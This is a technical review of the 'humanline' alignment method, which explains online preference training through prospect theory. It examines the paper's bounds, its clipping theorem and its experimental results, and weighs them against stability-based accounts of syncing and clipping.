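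Liu and colleagues argue that online training works because fresh answers resemble what people think the model might say, and that clipping adds a human bias about probability. If so, a loss that already contains the bias shouldn't need fresh answers. They built such losses, called humanline variants. On their main measure, these did about as well with old answers as online training did with fresh ones, though the results are more convincing than the explanation.

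### The argument from perceived probability

As in KTO, the outcome is an output's implied reward. Liu and colleagues assume that people overweight extreme outcomes among a chatbot's answers the same way they do in a gamble for money.

Write ω for the distribution people perceive and $Q$ for the distribution that supplies the training data. Proposition 3.4 limits how far the average value under one can differ from the average under the other:

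$$|u(\omega)-u(Q)|\le \|v\|_\infty\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

Here $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest magnitude the value function can reach. If the training data closely match people's perceptions, the average value in training is close to the value people would feel.

The bound is too loose to rank real datasets. KTO's values lie between 0 and 1 at the default weights, so two averages can differ by at most 1, and the bound reaches 1 at a divergence of just 0.5 nats. A fixed dataset also omits most possible answers, and the divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ omits an answer that people consider possible.

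The proof also departs from the 1992 theory by requiring a bounded value function, which rules out the 1992 power curve, and by treating the perceived weights as probabilities that add up to 1. For an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100, the 1992 weights are 0.61 and 0.26, which add up to 0.86 before rounding.

The claim that online data are closer to human perception therefore rests on a separate argument. Answers from a weaker model tend to have lower implied rewards than the policy's own answers, and those from a stronger model tend to have higher ones. In both cases, the distribution of outcomes differs from the policy's own, while fresh answers match it except for the human distortion. Liu and colleagues describe this claim as proven, but they support it with illustrative curves. Their proofs cover the bound and two results about rejecting and clipping tokens.

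### From rejecting tokens to clipping

Because nobody can sample directly from people's perceptions, Liu and colleagues use rejection sampling, which draws from one distribution and discards some of the draws so that the rest follow another. For simplicity, they assume that outcomes more extreme than a given output have almost no total probability, and that outputs are long enough for the denominator of the weighting function to be close to 1. An output of probability $p$ then has a perceived weight of about $p^{\gamma}$, which they can calculate token by token.

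For example, suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. With γ = 0.61, the perceived probabilities are 79% and 21% after rescaling. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, or about 1.64, would give the same result. In their instruction-following experiments, Liu and colleagues instead sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which turns 90% and 10% into 96% and 4%, and discarded the least likely tokens. By the theory's standard, this distorted the probabilities in the wrong direction, yet online training still beat offline training.

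Proposition 4.1 gives the rule for rejecting tokens drawn from the reference model. It discards a token when

$$\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})<M B\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad B\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\gamma,1)$$

where $M$ is an upper bound on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This rule doesn't reproduce the perceived distribution. It accepts a token with a probability proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\gamma}$, so the accepted tokens follow $\pi_\theta^{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\gamma}$, rescaled to add up to 1. If both models give the two tokens 90% and 10%, the rule accepts both equally often and leaves the probabilities at 90% and 10%, with no human distortion at all. The proof applies the exponent γ to both models, which would be right only if the tokens came from people's perception of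 the reference model. Its first condition is that they come from the reference model itself.

Liu and colleagues then generalise the rule into humanline sampling, which adds a second test for tokens whose probability has risen too far and lets both parameters of each Beta distribution vary. Rejected tokens stay in the text but don't contribute to the gradient.

Clipping is a limiting case of this wider family (Theorem 4.3). If $B$ has parameters $n\epsilon_P/M$ and $n(1-\epsilon_P/M)$, its mean is $\epsilon_P/M$ and its variance shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. In the limit, $B$ is a constant, and the test rejects every token with a ratio below $\epsilon_P$. The second test sets an upper threshold $\epsilon_R$ in the same way. With thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2, tokens outside PPO's usual range have no gradient, as in the clipped part of its objective.

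The theorem's algebra is correct, but the human parameter γ disappears in the limit. With γ = 0.61, $B$ has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a token with a given ratio is sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. In the limit, $B$ is no longer random, and the engineer can choose any thresholds. The theorem therefore shows that clipping and the rejection rule belong to one flexible family, which is a much weaker result than showing that clipping reproduces a human bias.

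### The method

Humanline variants change a loss in two ways. The first, syncing, copies the policy into the reference model every $k$ steps, after the loss calculation but before the policy update. With $k=1$, each loss compares the policy with the version from one update earlier, rather than with a frozen starting model.

The second change clips each token's log-ratio to a range, here −1.5 to 1.5, before the loss uses it. This limits the counted change in a token's probability to a factor of at most 4.5 in either direction. For example, if a desirable output has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.2, −0.4 and 2.0, clipping lowers its implied reward from 1.8 to 1.3 nats, and the third token has no gradient. Unlike PPO's clipping, this also removes the gradient from tokens that have moved the wrong way, so a token in a desirable output that has become ten times less likely receives no gradient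 to make it more likely again.

Liu and colleagues justify syncing by arguing that the standard for judging a policy changes as the policy improves. That makes sense for users who compare a new chatbot with the previous release. With $k=1$, however, a gain or loss is the effect of a single training update, which no user sees.

Frequent syncing also reduces the effect of KTO's value function, because the margins stay near the steep part of the logistic curve, which is almost straight. For example, if one update raises a 300-token answer's log-probability by 3 nats and the reference point is zero, KTO's gradient factor at β = 0.25, the value used here, is 0.218, or 87% of its maximum.

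### Instruction-following

The main experiment trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 preference pairs from a version of UltraFeedback labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. For online training, the policy wrote eight new answers to each prompt, and ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. The policy did this in rounds of 1,024 prompts, so even the online data were up to 32 updates old.

GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives win rates adjusted for the judge's bias toward longer answers, with the unadjusted rates in brackets.

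| Loss | Offline | Humanline, offline data | Online | Humanline, online data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) | 22.8 (18.8) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) | 26.8 (23.6) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) | 26.1 (21.6) |

On the adjusted measure, online training scored 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, and the humanline variants closed nearly the whole gap. Each score has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so methods that look equal could still differ by up to about 4 points.

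The unadjusted rates are less favourable. Humanline DPO closed 59% of the gap and humanline KTO only 11%. The KTO model's answers were about a fifth shorter than those from online training, which is why the adjustment matters so much. When the offline answers came from Gemma2-9B-Instruct instead, humanline KTO reached an unadjusted 20.3, slightly above online training's 19.5.

The main offline data were also close to the policy at the start of training, because another copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct had generated them, although they were out of date by the end. Liu and colleagues found that the variants work best when the reference model initially gives the data's tokens a high average log-probability. Results were significantly worse in the least likely quarter of the data, where that average was between −1.03 and −0.36. The researchers attribute this to more frequent clipping, which leaves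 less to learn from.

A larger experiment shows how much the source of the data matters. Gemma2-27B-Instruct was trained with DPO on two models' answers to the same prompts.

| Training of Gemma2-27B-Instruct | Adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| Offline, Llama3-8B answers | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| Humanline, Llama3-8B answers | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Offline, Gemma2-9B answers | 56.6 | 45.2 |
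| Humanline, Gemma2-9B answers | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| Online | 66.5 | 74.2 |

Changing the source of the answers helped ordinary DPO as much as the humanline changes did, although β differed between the two sources. With the better answers, the humanline variant matched online training on the adjusted measure but was still 13 points behind on the unadjusted measure, far more than sampling error would explain.

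On four H100 GPUs, humanline GRPO with offline data took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took over 12 times as long. The online run didn't overlap generating answers with training on them, so humanline GRPO's speed advantage over a more efficient online system would be smaller.

### Mathematics

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO, mostly rewarding correct final answers. When the model wrote new solutions every 64 steps instead of every step, ordinary GRPO did significantly worse, even though the total number of solutions was the same. Humanline GRPO on the 64-step schedule and online GRPO both scored 0.593 on MATH500. That test has 500 problems, so a true difference of up to about six percentage points could go undetected.

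Human psychology has no obvious role here, as with KTO's success on software tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a human bias may still help because the model reasons in language, which is a human abstraction. The theory would then apply to anything a language model writes, which would make it hard to test.

The best syncing frequency also differed between the tasks. Syncing every step worked best for instruction following, though intervals of up to four steps did no harm. In mathematics, syncing every step made the rewards collapse, but intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked. The perceptual theory does not explain why people's standards should change every step for instruction following and every 12 steps for mathematics. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to instability in a smaller model.

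### Perception or stability

Syncing accounts for most of the improvement in instruction following. Without it, the humanline models did no better than ordinary offline ones, but syncing without clipping did not match online training.

Reinforcement learning already has a reason to compare the policy with a recent version of itself. In the standard account, given in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), the probability ratios used to learn from old answers become unstable as the policy moves away from the model that generated those answers. Engineers therefore keep each change within a "trust region" around an earlier policy. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that clipping was essential for stable training in experiments with two, four and eight updates per batch of answers.

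*AsyncWebRL* (2026) explains why the age of the earlier policy matters. A ratio that compares the current model with the one that wrote the answers reflects both the age of the data and the size of the current update. Old data alone can then push many tokens outside the clipping range, which slows training. *AsyncWebRL* therefore measures the two separately. Humanline syncing has a similar effect, because at $k=1$ the ratio reflects only one update, however old the answer is.

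One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons fits poorly with the perceptual account. Humanline sampling, with its random thresholds, is closer to the theory than fixed clipping is, so one would expect sampling to work better if the human bias were responsible for the gains. But clipping performed as well and was more stable. The range of −1.5 to 1.5 also came from benchmark results, not from an estimate of γ.

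The humanline paper cites as support a comparison with another form of syncing, based on trust regions. In that method, the reference model copies the policy after an update instead of before it, so the two are identical when training resumes. It did much worse, which shows that the order matters, but the perceptual theory doesn't predict the order. It is also unclear what the sync interval counts. The other method synced every 1,024 steps, the best setting in the paper's search, but one pass through 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes only about 313 steps. If the 1,024 steps are updates, a single pass would have ended before the first sync.

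Other methods make old data useful without any human distortion:

- *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes an acceptance test for individual tokens, much like humanline sampling, that identifies those still typical of the current policy. It improved three reinforcement-learning algorithms at each of three levels of data age, accepting 80% to 95% of tokens.
- *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with 24 updates on the same batch. Its weights don't depend on the current policy, so they don't grow as the policy changes.
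- *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) surveys methods that cap or discard extreme probability ratios so that a few outliers can't dominate an update.

In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says that the model GLM-5 used a combination of online and humanline alignment. The model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes ignoring every token whose ratio falls above or below a set range. This resembles humanline clipping in that it applies in both directions. But the ratio compares the policy with the model that wrote the answer, not with a regularly synced reference model, so GLM-5's method lacks the part of humanline training that helped most. The report also gives a different reason for the masking, which is that extreme differences between policies make training unstable.

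### Why online training helps

Liu and colleagues regard their explanation of the online advantage as complementary to three earlier ones: online data may cover more of the answers that matter, may train the model to write good answers and not just to tell them from bad ones, or may make the search for a good policy simpler.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) develops the first of these mathematically for a simplified class of models. A fixed dataset contains limited information about the best policy, and learning from it is slow if it rarely includes the kind of answers that policy would give. An online learner can improve its policy after the first batch and then generate a more informative second batch. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, adds that fresh comparisons can reveal mistakes in a model's ranking of answers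 that fixed comparisons miss. For example, a chatbot that starts inventing references during training can't learn that this is bad from old answers that contain no invented references.

The humanline results count against the idea that fresh answers are always necessary. If they were, no change to the loss could have made old answers match them on the adjusted measure. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) supports the same conclusion without drawing on psychology. It reports training on a fixed set of solutions to maths problems. With small batches, the model received 1,259 updates on increasingly old data and averaged 44.2% on five maths tests, compared with 157 updates and 41.9% with large batches. But when the number of updates was held constant, occasional new solutions were still important.

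Coverage may still explain why the humanline variants don't always match online training. The 27-billion-parameter model matched it only when trained on answers from the better source, and even then did not match it on the unadjusted win rate. Both results fit the view that training with a different loss can make better use of old answers but can't add information missing from them.

### Testing the perceptual account

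Liu and colleagues present the match with online training as an observed pattern, not a guarantee, and they accept that prospect theory may not extend to language models. They consider it impractical to measure people's perceptions over very large sets of possible outputs. Their paper was presented at ICLR 2026, but there appears to be no published independent replication so far.

They also ask whether γ should vary between people. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study, suggests that it might need to. Participants chose whether to compensate for a disturbance that a robot produced with varying probability, and their responses varied greatly from person to person. If perceptions of chatbots vary as much, a single value of γ would suit few users.

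A small experiment could measure those perceptions directly. Researchers could show people repeated answers to a question with only five possible replies, then ask how often the chatbot gives each one. The results would show whether people overestimate the rare replies, and whether they do so because a reply is rare or because it is unusually good or bad. Prospect theory predicts the latter because it ranks outcomes by value, while the shortcut $p^{\gamma}$ depends only on probability.

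A training experiment could keep syncing and clipping fixed and sample online answers at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.64. If online training works because it matches human perception, the highest temperature should do best, even though it makes the text less coherent. The stability account predicts no such advantage.
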